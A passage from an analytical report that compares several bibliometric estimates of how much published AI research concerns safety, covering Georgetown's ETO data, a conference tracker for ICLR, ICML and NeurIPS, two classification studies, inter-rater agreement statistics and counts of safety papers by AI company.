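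The denominator also affects comparisons between countries. Medical papers are about 15% of American AI research but 6% of China's. Leaving them out raises the American safety share to 5.3% and the Chinese share to 1.6%, which widens the gap a little.

### Chinese-language and unpublished research

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts a paper as English-language if it has an English title or abstract, so a paper written in Chinese can still qualify. But the database lacks many of these papers because they appear only in Chinese journals that its sources do not cover. ETO blames Chinese policies that have made this material hard to obtain, and says that earlier versions of the database covered it better.

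Including these papers would raise China's totals, but it might lower the worldwide safety share. Suppose half a million AI articles are missing and 1.5% of them concern safety, the same share as among the Chinese papers ETO covers. Adding them would reduce the worldwide share from 3.1% to 2.7%. Half a million is only an illustration, since nobody has a reliable count, and the safety share of papers published only in Chinese could differ from 1.5%.

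Secret research by companies and armed forces is even harder to account for, because ETO cannot know how much there is. If companies withhold more of their capabilities results than of their safety results, the published literature overstates safety's share of all research. But it could also understate that share. Semafor noted that technology companies would describe safety as part of their ordinary product work, much of which never becomes a paper.

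### Citations to safety papers

Safety papers are cited more than other AI papers, with an average of 33 citations against 16 in the first release and 28 against 16 in the second. This might mean that safety research is better than one would expect from its small share, or at least that other researchers find it useful.

Part of the difference comes from where the papers are written. American papers get more citations than most, and they make up 21% of safety research but only 14% of AI research. Comparing papers from the same country removes this effect:

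| Country | Citations per safety article | Citations per AI article |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 48.1 | 33.9 |
| United Kingdom | 37.8 | 34.2 |
| China | 35.5 | 22.3 |
| India | 13.0 | 11.4 |

The advantage remains but varies a lot, from about 11% in Britain to 59% in China.

A small group of heavily cited papers also raises the averages. The 1,643 American articles among the most-cited tenth of safety research are 14% of American safety articles but received 68% of the citations. The remaining American safety articles still averaged about 18 citations each, compared with 10 or 11 for American AI articles outside the most-cited tenth of AI research, so a few famous papers don't fully explain the higher average for American safety research.

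The field's growth may partly explain this, however. When a field grows quickly, its early papers can collect many citations whatever their quality, because there are many later papers to cite them. Growth also means that more of the papers are recent and have had little time to collect citations, which may be why the safety average fell from 33 to 28. Even a fair comparison would mostly measure influence on other researchers, as Martin argued, and a paper can be influential because it introduced a popular benchmark or an attack with no known defense.

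## Safety papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences

Counting only papers at leading machine learning conferences excludes much of the applied work in Georgetown's corpus. A public tracker released in 2026 does this for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). It covers all 55,794 papers the three conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, except those from NeurIPS 2026.

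The tracker's authors gave each title and abstract to a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and had it choose one of four classes:

- AI safety, which covers frontier systems (the most capable ones) and misalignment (systems pursuing aims that their developers did not intend)
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

Only the first class counts as safety research. The fourth is an imprecise measure of capabilities research because the model had to assign every paper to a class, including proofs in learning theory and methods for predicting the weather. The authors say the border between safety and neighbouring fields is fuzzy, so they publish their sorting instructions and the model's reasoning for each paper. They do not report precision or recall in their write-up.

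In the table below, the last two columns are calculated from the tracker's yearly counts.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Other papers per safety paper | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | 299 | 2,683 |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 140 | 3,617 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 150 | 4,612 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 103 | 4,902 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 65 | 6,417 |
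| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 23 | 8,165 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 15 | 10,761 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | 11 | 9,981 |

Safety papers went from one in 300 to one in 12, even as the absolute gap nearly quadrupled.

The doubling times show how much faster safety papers grew:

| Period | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 0.9 years | 2.8 years |
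| 2019–2026, without NeurIPS in 2026 | 1.0 years | 3.3 years |
| 2023–2025 | 0.7 years | 2.3 years |

The share of accepted papers that were about safety rose by little more than one percentage point in the four years to 2023, then almost tripled in 2024, when the number of safety papers grew by 266% and the number of all papers by 35%. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 probably explains much of the jump, because 2024 was the first year in which all three conferences' submission deadlines fell after it.

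### Growth from a base of nine papers

According to the tracker, the yearly number of safety papers increased "over 100 times" from 2019 to 2026. The count rose from 9 to 999, a factor of 111, but this factor is so large partly because the starting count was very small.

The tracker covers every accepted paper, so there is no sampling error in the usual sense. Chance still affected the count. A research group might have missed a deadline, or a different reviewer might have rejected a paper. The Poisson distribution is the standard model for counts of this kind. If the underlying rate is $\lambda$ papers a year, the probability of seeing exactly $k$ is:

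$$P(X=k)=\frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

The 95% interval for the underlying rate in 2019 runs from about 4 to 17 papers, because a rate of 4.1 gives a 2.5% chance of seeing nine or more papers and a rate of 17.1 gives a 2.5% chance of seeing nine or fewer. The growth factor could therefore be anywhere from roughly 60 to 240.

Later starting years give much narrower ranges:

| Starting year | Safety papers | 95% interval | Growth factor to 2026 | Range |
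|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 4–17 | 111 | 58–243 |
| 2020 | 26 | 17–38 | 38 | 26–59 |
| 2023 | 101 | 82–123 | 9.9 | 8.1–12.1 |
| 2024 | 370 | 333–410 | 2.7 | 2.4–3.0 |

These ranges ignore the uncertainty in the 2026 count, which is only about 6% either way. Moving the start year from 2019 to 2020 cuts the growth factor by almost two-thirds. The tenfold growth since 2023 is a much safer figure to quote than the hundredfold growth since 2019. The same applies to the share. Given the 2019 interval, the reported 25-fold rise could be anything from 13-fold to 55-fold, while the rise since 2023 is about 5.5-fold, with a range of 4.5 to 6.7.

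Sorting errors also matter more when there are few safety papers. The language model flagged only nine papers in 2019, so it wrongly flagged at most a third of 1% of that year's papers. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 37 papers in 2026, which would hardly affect a count of 999. The rate may have risen, though, because borderline papers about language models are now much more common.

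Missed papers are a bigger worry. Adversarial examples were already a busy topic in 2019, yet the tracker has only nine safety papers of any kind for that year. Its definition focuses on frontier systems and misalignment, so it may fit few papers from a time when most researchers worked on image classifiers and game-playing systems. If so, some of the measured growth comes from AI research moving towards the kind of system the definition covers.

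### What the missing conference changes

The tracker's figures for 2026 leave out NeurIPS, which had set 24 September as the date for telling authors its decisions. This omission makes the field appear to shrink slightly in the last row of the yearly table, and the absolute gap with it, though neither did.

NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers to its main track in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Paper Copilot, a site that collects conference statistics, lists 3,703 accepted papers for ICLR that year, and its *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* lists 3,260 for ICML. The three figures add up to 12,253, four more than the tracker's total for 2025.

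A fair comparison of 2026 with 2025 uses only ICLR and ICML in both years. Their accepted papers rose 72%, from 6,963 to 11,979. (The official 2026 total is slightly lower, at 11,907. ICLR (2026) reports 5,355 accepted papers and ICML (2026) reports 6,552.) According to the tracker, safety's share is similar at all three conferences. If ICLR and ICML had the average share of 6.1% in 2025, they accepted about 420 safety papers that year, and the number rose 136% to 999 in 2026, compared with the 34% rise in the yearly table.

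The share suffers much less from the gap in the data. Suppose that NeurIPS accepts 5,290 papers again in 2026:

| Safety share at NeurIPS 2026 | Safety papers, all three conferences | Safety share, all three conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1%, the 2025 average | about 1,320 | 7.6% |
| 8.3%, as at the other two | about 1,440 | 8.3% |
| 10% | about 1,530 | 8.8% |

Adding NeurIPS would raise the count by 32% to 53% but change the share by less than one percentage point. With 1,440 safety papers, the absolute gap would be about 14,400, so it would have widened sharply instead of narrowing.

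On a like-for-like basis, safety papers made up 12% of the year-on-year increase in accepted papers at the three conferences in 2024, 11% in 2025, and about 11% at ICLR and ICML in 2026. Safety's share of all accepted papers has been rising towards this level because earlier years had so few safety papers. If safety papers continue to make up 11–12% of the increase, their share of all papers will level off there. It can rise further only if they make up a larger part of future growth.

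### Three conferences as the denominator

The tracker's 8.3% is well above the 2–3% from Georgetown's ETO, even though the tracker defines safety research more narrowly. ETO includes explainability and unwanted bias, which the tracker classifies separately, and it could also count a paper on, for example, a tumour detector that fails on scans from a new hospital.

The tracker's share looks so high mainly because it is an annual figure for 2026, while Georgetown's latest figure pools 2019 to 2024. Over those six years, the tracker has 585 safety papers out of 31,566, or 1.9%, which is below Georgetown's share.

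By 2024, the tracker's annual share was no longer clearly lower than Georgetown's, despite the tracker's narrower definition. If Georgetown's safety count grew by 160–340% over the six years and its AI count by about 80%, its share for 2024 was around 3.5–4.3%, compared with the tracker's 4.2%. The choice of venues probably offset the narrower definition. The three conferences accepted about 2% as many papers in 2024 as Georgetown counts across all AI research, and they publish far fewer of the applied studies common in Georgetown's corpus.

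The choice of these three conferences is somewhat arbitrary. The Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026) reports that the main computer vision conference accepted 4,089 papers. Adding them to the tracker would lower the 2026 share of safety papers to 6.2% if none concerned safety and to 7.0% if 3% did. These lower figures would be just as defensible, because computer vision is as much a part of AI as anything at ICML.

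All three conferences are also selective. NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of the valid submissions to its main track in 2025, and ICLR accepted 27.4% in 2026. The tracker's share therefore depends on reviewers' decisions as well as on what researchers wrote. If reviewers accepted 30% of safety papers and 25% of the others, safety papers that made up 7.0% of submissions would make up 8.3% of accepted papers. Nobody has published acceptance rates for safety papers alone, so it is unknown whether review raises or lowers the share.

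Looking at only a few conferences allows a better comparison between safety research and language model research, which grew faster than AI research as a whole in Georgetown's data. Kommersant's *Кнут, пряник и галлюцинации* (2026), a Russian newspaper article on ICLR, reports that the conference accepted up to 100 papers directly about large language models in 2023 and 851 in 2026. ICLR's total rose from 1,573 to 5,355 papers, so the language model share rose from about 6% to 16%, or roughly 2.5-fold. Safety's share at the tracker's conferences rose 5.5-fold over the same years. Safety research at these conferences therefore seems to have grown faster than even language model research, though the two overlap a good deal and the newspaper and the tracker may classify papers differently.

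### Workshops, preprints and forum posts

The tracker's figures closely match the official ones for 2025, so it covers the conferences' main tracks and little else. NeurIPS has separate tracks for position papers and for evaluations and datasets, and nobody can submit the same paper to two tracks at once. A new test for dangerous capabilities might well go to the evaluations track, and an argument about how to govern AI might go to the position paper track.

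The tracker also leaves out workshops, smaller meetings on narrower topics held alongside each conference, where researchers often present early results. For 2026, NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals, ICLR (2026) accepted 40 from 135, and ICML had 44. Not every workshop publishes papers, but if these 186 averaged 30 each, they would add more than 5,500 papers. Some of those papers would later reach a main track, so an analyst who added workshops would have to avoid counting them twice.

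Much safety research appears outside conferences, in preprints, reports and blog posts, according to the tracker. Another database gives some idea of how much is missing from the main conference tracks. Its compiler started from about 350 known safety papers, collected the roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them, and used a language model to pick out the ones about safety. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers since 2020, compared with 2,319 in the tracker. The two use different definitions, so preprints don't account for all of the difference. The database also misses most blog posts and other work that never appeared on the main preprint server.

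For earlier years, the best evidence is a bibliography of research on the safety of "transformative" AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. Its compilers included only work motivated by concern about the safety of such AI. Even with this strict test, they found 92 technical papers and manuscripts from 2019, ten times the tracker's count for that year. Technical safety papers from organisations with a safety focus fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, but the total rose when blog posts were included. The compilers warned that a typical blog post is a smaller piece of research than a typical paper and that their coverage of posts was haphazard.

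Counts of accepted papers miss some safety research done outside companies, including work that never becomes public. By 2020 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest non-profits in the field, had stopped publishing its research by default. AI Impacts, which studies the likely course of AI development, put much of its work on a blog and a wiki instead of in papers.

Other AI research goes missing from the conferences as well, so these omissions do not automatically make the safety share too low. What matters is the relative size of the losses. Let $a$ be the fraction of safety research that reaches a main track, and $b$ the same fraction for all other AI research. Then:

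$$\left(\frac{S}{N}\right)_{\text{observed}} = \frac{a}{b}\left(\frac{S}{N}\right)_{\text{true}}$$

In 2026 the tracker has one safety paper for every 11 others. The true ratio would be one to 5.5 if safety research were half as likely as other research to reach a main track, and one to 22 if it were twice as likely. Safety research often appears in forum posts and reports, which suggests that only a small share of it reaches a main track. But the share of other research that does could also be small, because companies keep much of their capabilities work to themselves.

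The trend would also be misleading if $a/b$ changed over time. For example, if safety researchers who once wrote for forums began submitting to conferences, the tracker would record growth even if the amount of research stayed the same. If $a/b$ had tripled since 2019, the 25-fold rise in share would correspond to only about an eightfold rise in the underlying research.

### Who writes the papers

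The tracker identifies who was behind the safety papers by searching each paper's first page and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an affiliation, a credit for support or a passing mention. The analysis retrieved about 2,300 of the 2,328 papers but lacked the text of 45 papers from ICML 2026. About 600 papers had a confirmed link to a name on the list.

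In 2019, five of the nine safety papers (56%) had a tracked organisation or funder behind them. In 2026, 150 of 954 (16%) did. The authors describe this fall as the safety organisations' share "slightly shrinking". Nine papers are too few to give a precise share (the 95% interval runs from 21% to 86%), so it is safer to compare 2026 with all the earlier years together. Roughly 450 of the 1,330 safety papers from 2019 to 2025, or about a third, had such a link, so the 2026 share was about half the earlier average. The authors estimate that their search missed around 10% of affiliations, which is not nearly enough to explain the drop.

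The safety organisations published more papers even as their share fell. Most of the growth came from papers with no confirmed link to these organisations, which rose from four to about 800. Their authors probably include many university researchers who took up safety topics when language models became popular. These researchers routinely submit to conferences, while the older safety organisations often wrote for each other on forums. That makes it more likely that $a/b$ rose, and that the tracker overstates how fast safety research as a whole has grown. Its creators present it as a study of how safety is entering mainstream AI research and say it should not stand in for a study of the whole safety field.

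The ranking of organisations depends on how the authors assign credit:

| Organisation | Papers it led | Papers with any affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, a fellowship programme | 48 | |
| Mila, a research institute in Quebec | 46 | |
| Google DeepMind | 42 | 107 |
| OpenAI | | 74 |
| Anthropic | | 51 |

For the first column, a company got credit only if its own researchers led the paper, but a fellowship programme could get credit from the acknowledgements alone. The count was also admittedly lenient with Mila, which got credit for some papers that its members had only co-written or mentored. Counting any affiliation puts the large companies ahead. Universities were more prominent in Georgetown's broader count, where the largest producers were Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. The tracker's list was built to find safety organisations, so it's a poor guide to how much ordinary universities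 contribute.

Open Philanthropy is credited in 120 of the safety papers, far more than any other charitable funder, but that is only about 5% of them. The Long-Term Future Fund is credited in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8.

The authors conclude that efforts to help the field should focus on the quality, relevance and long-term impact of the research, instead of only increasing the number of papers and researchers. Their authorship data support part of this. If people outside the safety organisations already produce hundreds of papers a year, funding a few extra papers changes the total very little. But the tracker does not measure how much any paper reduces risk. The authors considered scoring papers for relevance to existential risk, and decided against it because language models judged this poorly and even human judgements could contradict one another.

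## The same papers sorted by two definitions of safety

Most of the papers in Silva and Oduro's count also come from the tracker's three conferences. Silva and Oduro wanted to know whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people. Drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, they argue that the field's idea of catastrophe leaves out harms that fall mainly on Black communities, and they stated in advance which results would contradict this argument. To test it, they had to decide which of 69,290 papers concerned safety, and the safety trend is a by-product of that work.

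Of the 2,182 safety papers Silva and Oduro found, eight mention race and none names Black communities. Of 254 papers that focus on race, three describe the harm in safety terms. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this result comes partly from their definition, which places most research on social bias under ethics. They therefore added measures that don't depend on the labels, such as the wording of each paper's abstract and the conference that accepted the paper.

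Silva and Oduro deliberately define safety narrowly. They follow the safety frameworks of leading AI companies, which set out the dangers that would make a company act, because they wanted to examine what those frameworks leave out. Quoting their totals as the size of the whole safety field uses the definition for a purpose they did not intend.

### Screening, then confirming

Silva and Oduro gave each title and abstract to a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which assigned the paper to one of four classes:

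- safety, meaning work on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk
- ethics, meaning work on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
- reliability, meaning robustness, uncertainty and explanation for narrow or already deployed models
- general machine learning, meaning everything else

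The model had instructions to label uncertain cases as safety or ethics, because a later stage could remove papers but not restore them. This screening stage kept 3,172 papers as safety and 5,202 as ethics.

In the confirming stage, a variant of the same model reread each kept abstract, with much longer instructions and worked examples of borderline cases. It rated the safety or ethics concern as a side note, a goal equal to the paper's others, or the main goal. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers where the concern was a side note, which left 69% of the safety papers and 81% of the ethics papers. This stage could not move a paper into a different class, even when the model recorded that another class would fit better.

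The row for 2021–2022 in this table comes from subtracting the other years from the total:

| Year | Accepted papers | Confirmed safety papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 but stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers, so safety overtook ethics in 2025. The flat ethics share is mildly reassuring about the safety trend, because if the model were just more likely to label recent abstracts as concerned with harm, the ethics share would probably have risen too.

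### Where the two definitions disagree

Roytburg and Miller (2025) had already sorted many of the same papers differently in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They examined whether safety researchers and ethics researchers work together, and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one group or the other. They collected 102,329 papers from machine learning, language processing and ethics venues for 2020–2025. Their corpus includes some workshops, which Silva and Oduro left out, but no 2025 papers from NeurIPS or ICML.

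Roytburg and Miller first kept every paper that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. The safety keywords included "reward hacking", "out-of-distribution", "validation" and "testing". In a set of 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the safety keywords matched 91% of the safety papers but also 41% of the papers on other subjects. They therefore had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether each remaining paper's main contribution was to safety or ethics. Its instructions defined safety research as technical work to make advanced AI systems robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended, and listed robustness and interpretability among the topics.

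The two filters left 6,442 papers. Roytburg and Miller, who published the study in 2026, charted the combined yearly totals for safety and ethics, which rise from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024 and then drop to 1,275. The drop reflects the two missing conferences.

Silva and Oduro found 4,317 of these papers in their own corpus by matching titles. The table shows how their screening stage had classified them:

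| Roytburg and Miller's category | Papers | Safety | Ethics | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 4.7% | 81.1% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 27.3% | 9.6% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 19.2% | 18.3% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

(Roytburg and Miller's paper does not describe a separate explainability category, so it presumably comes from the data they released.)

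The two sortings mostly match on ethics but mostly differ on safety. The 27.3% is also an overestimate, because the confirming stage would have removed some of those papers.

The 583 papers that count as safety under Roytburg and Miller's definition but as reliability under Silva and Oduro's are the easiest to explain. Roytburg and Miller count robustness, uncertainty and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification) as safety research, whatever kind of system the paper studies. Silva and Oduro class such work as reliability when it studies narrow models, so that ordinary gains in reliability don't count as safety. A method that helps an image classifier notice unfamiliar inputs would be safety research by the first definition and reliability research by the second.

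Another 604 papers were classified as general machine learning. Silva and Oduro say these use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in conservative reinforcement learning. In that field, "conservative" usually describes a method that avoids overrating actions it has little data about, which may improve performance without having much to do with harm. But Roytburg and Miller built their keyword list around the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of which is how a system can explore without doing damage, and some of the 604 papers may address that problem. Neither pair reports checking these papers by hand, so it is unclear how many the keyword list wrongly included and how many the other method wrongly excluded.

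The remaining 181 papers were classified as ethics. Silva and Oduro's rules count explanations written for affected people as ethics, and also social bias in language models, unless a paper treats that bias mainly as a problem for frontier models. One example of safety research in Roytburg and Miller's instructions is a method that makes language models less likely to produce harmful content. If that content consists of racial stereotypes, a paper on the method could easily be ethics under Silva and Oduro's rules.

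Roytburg and Miller also missed many of Silva and Oduro's safety papers. The percentages in the table imply that only about 680 of the 3,172 screened safety papers are among the matched ones. NeurIPS and ICML in 2025 might account for 700 of the missing papers, but even excluding those, Roytburg and Miller's filters seem to have caught only something like a third of Silva and Oduro's papers. Their definition was broader, but they gave Gemini only papers that contained a listed keyword. The printed list includes "human feedback" but not "unlearning" (removing knowledge or abilities from a trained model) or "preference optimization" (a common way to train models on human judgements).

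The two studies found similar shares of safety papers, but the papers they counted are largely different, so studies with similar shares may not have measured the same research. In Roytburg and Miller's corpus, 2.8% of papers contain safety keywords but no ethics keywords, and the share is 3.4% if papers with both are included. In Silva and Oduro's corpus, 3.1% of papers are confirmed safety papers.

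### Research that becomes safety research when its subject changes

Part of the growth in the tracker's count may have come from research moving towards the systems its definition covers. Silva and Oduro's written rule could have the same effect, because they classify adversarial robustness as reliability for narrow vision models and as safety for large language models and agents.

Suppose researchers publish 100 papers on adversarial attacks in 2020 and another 100 in 2025. In 2020, 90 of the papers are about attacks on image classifiers and 10 are about attacks on language models. In 2025, the numbers are reversed. Under Silva and Oduro's rule, the number of safety papers rises ninefold, from 10 to 90, even though the amount of robustness research hasn't changed. Under Roytburg and Miller's definition, there are about 100 safety papers in both years.

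This could have happened on a large scale, given how quickly research on language models grew. Over the same period, work on understanding models fell from 56% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers to 33%, while work on attacking, constraining and testing them rose from 18% to 60%. The second group grew from about 6 papers to about 770, which accounted for three-fifths of the total increase in safety papers.

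By their figures, the robustness rule can explain only part of the growth. Over all six years, the safety class contains 127 papers on adversarial robustness and 422 on red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its failures). Even if all 549 were old reliability research on a new subject and had all appeared in 2025, removing them would leave 733 safety papers that year, or 3.6% of accepted papers, more than seven times the share in 2020.

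Other kinds of research could also have moved between classes. The 761 interpretability papers are the largest group in the safety class. Silva and Oduro count interpretability as safety if it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, but treat after-the-fact explanations of a narrow model's outputs as reliability. Under this definition, a researcher moves from reliability to safety by going from highlighting the pixels behind an image classifier's decision to studying a language model's internal representations. Training models on human preferences is another borderline case, because it can serve both safety and usefulness.

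Silva and Oduro plan to release their labels, which would let others check whether the reliability share fell while the safety share rose. If it did, relabelling would be a likely cause of some of the growth, but it would be a less likely cause if both shares rose.

A robustness researcher who switches to language models adds to the research on the most capable systems, but not to the total effort to make AI systems robust. A rising safety share doesn't distinguish this kind of switch from an increase in total effort.

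### What 98% agreement means

To test their labels, Silva and Oduro had Gemma 4, a model from a different family, repeat both stages on samples of papers with the same instructions. After weighting the sample to match the whole corpus, they found that the two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper (as either safety or ethics) or drop it.

That sounds almost perfect, but most papers are easy to drop. Each model kept only about 12% of papers, so two models that labelled papers at random at that rate would agree about 78% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let $p_o$ be the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, given how often each model uses each label:

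$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 0 when the models agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It is 0.89 for the keep-or-drop decision, which is high.

Agreement was weaker at the confirming stage. The two models agreed on 85% of decisions about whether safety or ethics was central enough to a paper, but kappa was only 0.46. The two figures imply that the models would have agreed on about 72% of decisions by chance, so their actual agreement was less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

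The study's model passed 77% of the papers at this stage, and a chance agreement of 72% implies that Gemma passed about 91%. Nearly all the disagreements must therefore have been papers that Gemma would have kept and the study's model dropped. With Gemma as the judge, the study would have counted about 7,600 safety and ethics papers instead of 6,408.

One of the two authors read the 34 sampled papers on which the models disagreed at this stage, and agreed with the study's model on 29. This supports the stricter judgement, although the author had helped write the definitions and so wasn't an independent judge.

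Kappa can also understate agreement when one answer is much more common than the other, because chance agreement is then high and a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. Silva and Oduro therefore also report a Gwet's AC1 of 0.79, which uses an estimate of chance agreement that is less sensitive to this imbalance. A kappa of 0.46 doesn't mean that half the labels are wrong.

Roytburg and Miller seem to have reported raw agreement as Cohen's kappa. They give a kappa of 0.925 between two people who checked 120 of Gemini's decisions, and say the two agreed on 111. But 111 divided by 120 is exactly 0.925, so the figure is the raw agreement. The real kappa is at most about 0.85, and only if the two people accepted about half of the papers.

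None of these figures measures accuracy, because two models can make the same mistake. Silva and Oduro checked by hand only the papers on which the models disagreed. Of the 200 papers that the study's model had kept in the screening sample, they found 18 that a person would have dropped. They found no safety or ethics papers that the study's model had wrongly dropped, but they would not have checked any that both models missed, so the recall of the screening stage is unknown.

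### How sorting errors distort a trend

Errors in sorting affect growth rates as well as totals. Let $p$ be the true share of safety papers, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, meaning the fraction of all other papers that get the safety label by mistake. The measured share $m$ is then:

$$m = r\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose labeling has a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 2%. If the true share of safety papers is 2%, the measured share is 1.6% from correct labels plus 1.96% from false positives, or about 3.6%. If the true share doubles to 4%, the measured share becomes 3.2% plus 1.92%, or about 5.1%. The measured share therefore grows by only 44% when the true share doubles, because false positives add almost the same amount in both years.

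Anyone who knows the two error rates can recover the true share by solving for $p$:

$$p = \frac{m-f}{r-f}$$

With the same error rates, a measured 3.56% gives $(0.0356-0.02)/(0.8-0.02)$, which is 2%.

Silva and Oduro's two-stage study shows the same effect in real data. They report that the confirmed safety share was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the screened share in every year, and conclude that the lenient first stage did not create the growth. The share does rise at both stages, but the growth factor differs greatly between them. If the gap was 1.5 points in both 2020 and 2025, the screened share rose fourfold, from about 2.0% to 7.9%, while the confirmed share, which comes from the stage with the lower kappa, rose 13-fold.

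The false-positive rate of the confirmed count must be much lower than the 2% in the example, at least for 2020. The measured share that year was 0.49%, and false positives alone can't have exceeded it. If both error rates stayed constant, recall cancels out of the growth factor, which becomes:

$$\frac{p_{2025}}{p_{2020}} = \frac{m_{2025}-f}{m_{2020}-f}$$

A constant false-positive rate therefore means that the true share grew by more than the measured one. Error rates that changed over time could have the opposite effect. The table gives both kinds of case, with a recall of 80% in 2025 throughout:

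| Assumed errors | True rise in safety share, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|
| Constant recall, no false positives | 13-fold |
| Constant recall, false-positive rate of 0.1% | 16-fold |
| Constant recall, false-positive rate of 0.25% | 25-fold |
| Constant recall, false-positive rate rising from 0 to 1% | 11-fold |
| Recall rising from 50% to 80%, no false positives | 8-fold |
| Recall and false-positive rate both rising as above | 7-fold |

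The last three cases are plausible. Safety papers from 2020 may have used wording that a model from 2026 is less likely to connect with safety, and the false-positive rate may have risen along with the number of borderline papers. But the error rates would have to change far more than this to make the growth disappear. The size of the increase is uncertain, probably more because of the choice of definition than because of these errors.

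### Two counts with almost the same classes

The conference tracker, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, put safety at 6.1% of accepted papers in 2025, close to Silva and Oduro's 6.4%. The two counts were also close in 2020 (0.7% and 0.5%), 2023 (1.5% in both) and 2024 (4.2% and 4.0%). These similar totals don't necessarily mean that one study confirms the other.

Silva and Oduro's count and the tracker's use similar methods. Both sort papers into four classes with nearly the same names, and both describe their safety class as covering "frontier" and "misalignment". Silva and Oduro's 19 safety subdomains include all 17 of the tracker's. Both counts used DeepSeek Flash models. Their corpora also overlap heavily, since 59% of Silva and Oduro's papers come from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

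Silva and Oduro do not list the tracker in their references, and the tracker's write-up does not mention them. Silva and Oduro say they adapted their safety subdomains from published research agendas, so the two groups may have worked from a common source, but neither group explains the resemblance.

The match between the two counts shows that the result is repeatable. Two groups applied much the same definition with related models and got much the same trend, even though one added a confirming stage and seven more venues. The match can't show whether the definition is good, and if DeepSeek's models tend to misread some kind of paper, both counts will contain the error. The tracker's creators adjusted their instructions until the results fitted their own criteria, so this adjustment isn't an outside check either.

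The comparison with Gemma is better evidence that the choice of model matters little. Given the same instructions, Gemma, which comes from another model family, put 95% of papers in the same one of the four classes, with a kappa of 0.85. Silva and Oduro classed only 27% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers as safety papers, but the two studies used different definitions, selection methods and models. Testing a different definition with the same screening method would show how much of the disagreement comes from the definition alone, but nobody has published such a test.

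Even the two similar counts differ on which kind of safety research was most common early on. In the tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022. In Silva and Oduro's count, more than half of the safety papers from 2020 were about understanding models. The two counts include only 26 and 34 safety papers for that year, so a few decisions about borderline papers could account for the difference.

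## What AI companies publish and whom they employ

A few companies build the most capable AI systems, so a shortfall in safety research would probably matter most at these companies. Several analysts have counted the companies' published research. Others have counted safety staff, partly because companies choose what to publish.

### Safety papers and safety shares by company

The newest count is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies. The count includes technical research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI, such as work on interpretability or tests for dangerous capabilities. It excludes capabilities research, papers on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the documents companies release to describe their models.

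| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| All nine companies | 22 | 40 | 41 | 24 | 127 |

The other four companies (xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral) had no such papers. The yearly total almost doubled between 2023 and 2025, while the number of safety papers at the three conferences in the tracker rose more than sevenfold. So the companies' work on extreme risks seems to explain little of the growth at the conferences, though the two counts use different definitions. Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the list up to July 2025 for his project AI Lab Watch, and the institute's staff then extended it, so the latest figures may be affected by a change in judgement.

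The index doesn't count the companies' other research, so it can't be used to calculate what share of their research is about safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimates this share for three companies. Its author collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016–2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021–2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. A Gemini model assigned each title probabilities of being about safety, capabilities or something else. The author rounded the safety probability to zero or one and fitted a curve to each company's results to estimate how its safety share changed over time.

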